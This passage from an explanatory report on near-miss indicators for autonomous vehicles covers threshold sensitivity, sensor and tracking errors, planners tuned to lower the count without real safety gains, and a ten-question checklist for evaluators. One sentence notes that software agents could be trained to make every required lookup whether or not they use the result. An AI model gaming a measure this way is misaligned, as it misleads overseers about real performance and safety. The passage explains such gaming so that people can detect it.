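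Small changes in a threshold have a large effect on the near-miss count because many near misses fall close to it. In the example with 2,000 events a year and a shape of −0.2, lowering the threshold from 1.5 to 1.4 seconds reduces the count to about 1,550. The fleet appears 23 percent safer, though nothing on the road has changed. A new sensor that overestimates each time to collision by 0.1 seconds has the same effect, and people may not notice because the official threshold is still 1.5 seconds.

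Tracking errors can create false near misses or hide real ones. Salah and colleagues warn that a perception system can do well on standard detection tests and still produce tracks too unstable for counting near misses. One cause is drift between the sensors' clocks. If two clocks differ by 0.2 seconds, a car moving at 10 m/s appears two metres from its true position, which is enough to cause either error.

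The hardest distortion to detect occurs when engineers tune the software to lower the near-miss count. If they penalise any time to collision below 1.5 seconds, the planner may learn to keep 1.6 seconds where it used to keep 1.4. The count then drops sharply, but the cars become only very slightly safer. The planner can keep its distance only from people it has detected, so the risk to an undetected pedestrian stays the same. A penalty on hard braking could be worse, since the car might learn to brake gently when a child runs into the road. Two signs of this tuning are a cluster of events just on the safe side of the threshold and no improvement in a second measure that nobody used in tuning.

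Developers could tune software agents in the same way, by training them to make every required lookup whether or not they use the result.

### A checklist for a claimed near-miss indicator

Somebody who has to judge a near-miss indicator, such as a regulator, an insurer or a safety manager, can ask:

1. Which failure should it predict, and does the claim concern dangerous places, a failure rate or new failure modes?
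2. What is the count divided by, and does that figure reflect the conditions in which the system operates?
3. Did anyone compare the indicator with real failures, and did those failures happen after the near misses?
4. How large is the effect? With enough data, "statistically significant" can describe a 1 percent difference.
5. Does it predict better than something simpler, such as traffic volume, hours worked or a map of ramps?
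6. If it gives a failure rate, how far does the rate move with a different threshold, a different proximity measure or half the data?
7. Have the threshold, the sensors and the tracking software stayed the same? If not, has anyone recalculated the old counts with the new settings?
8. Do the near misses include the kinds of event that cause the worst failures, or mainly those that are easiest to record?
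9. Which barrier stopped each event, and has anyone changed that barrier since?
10. Does anybody's pay, licence or training target depend on a low count, and is there a second measure that nobody has tuned?
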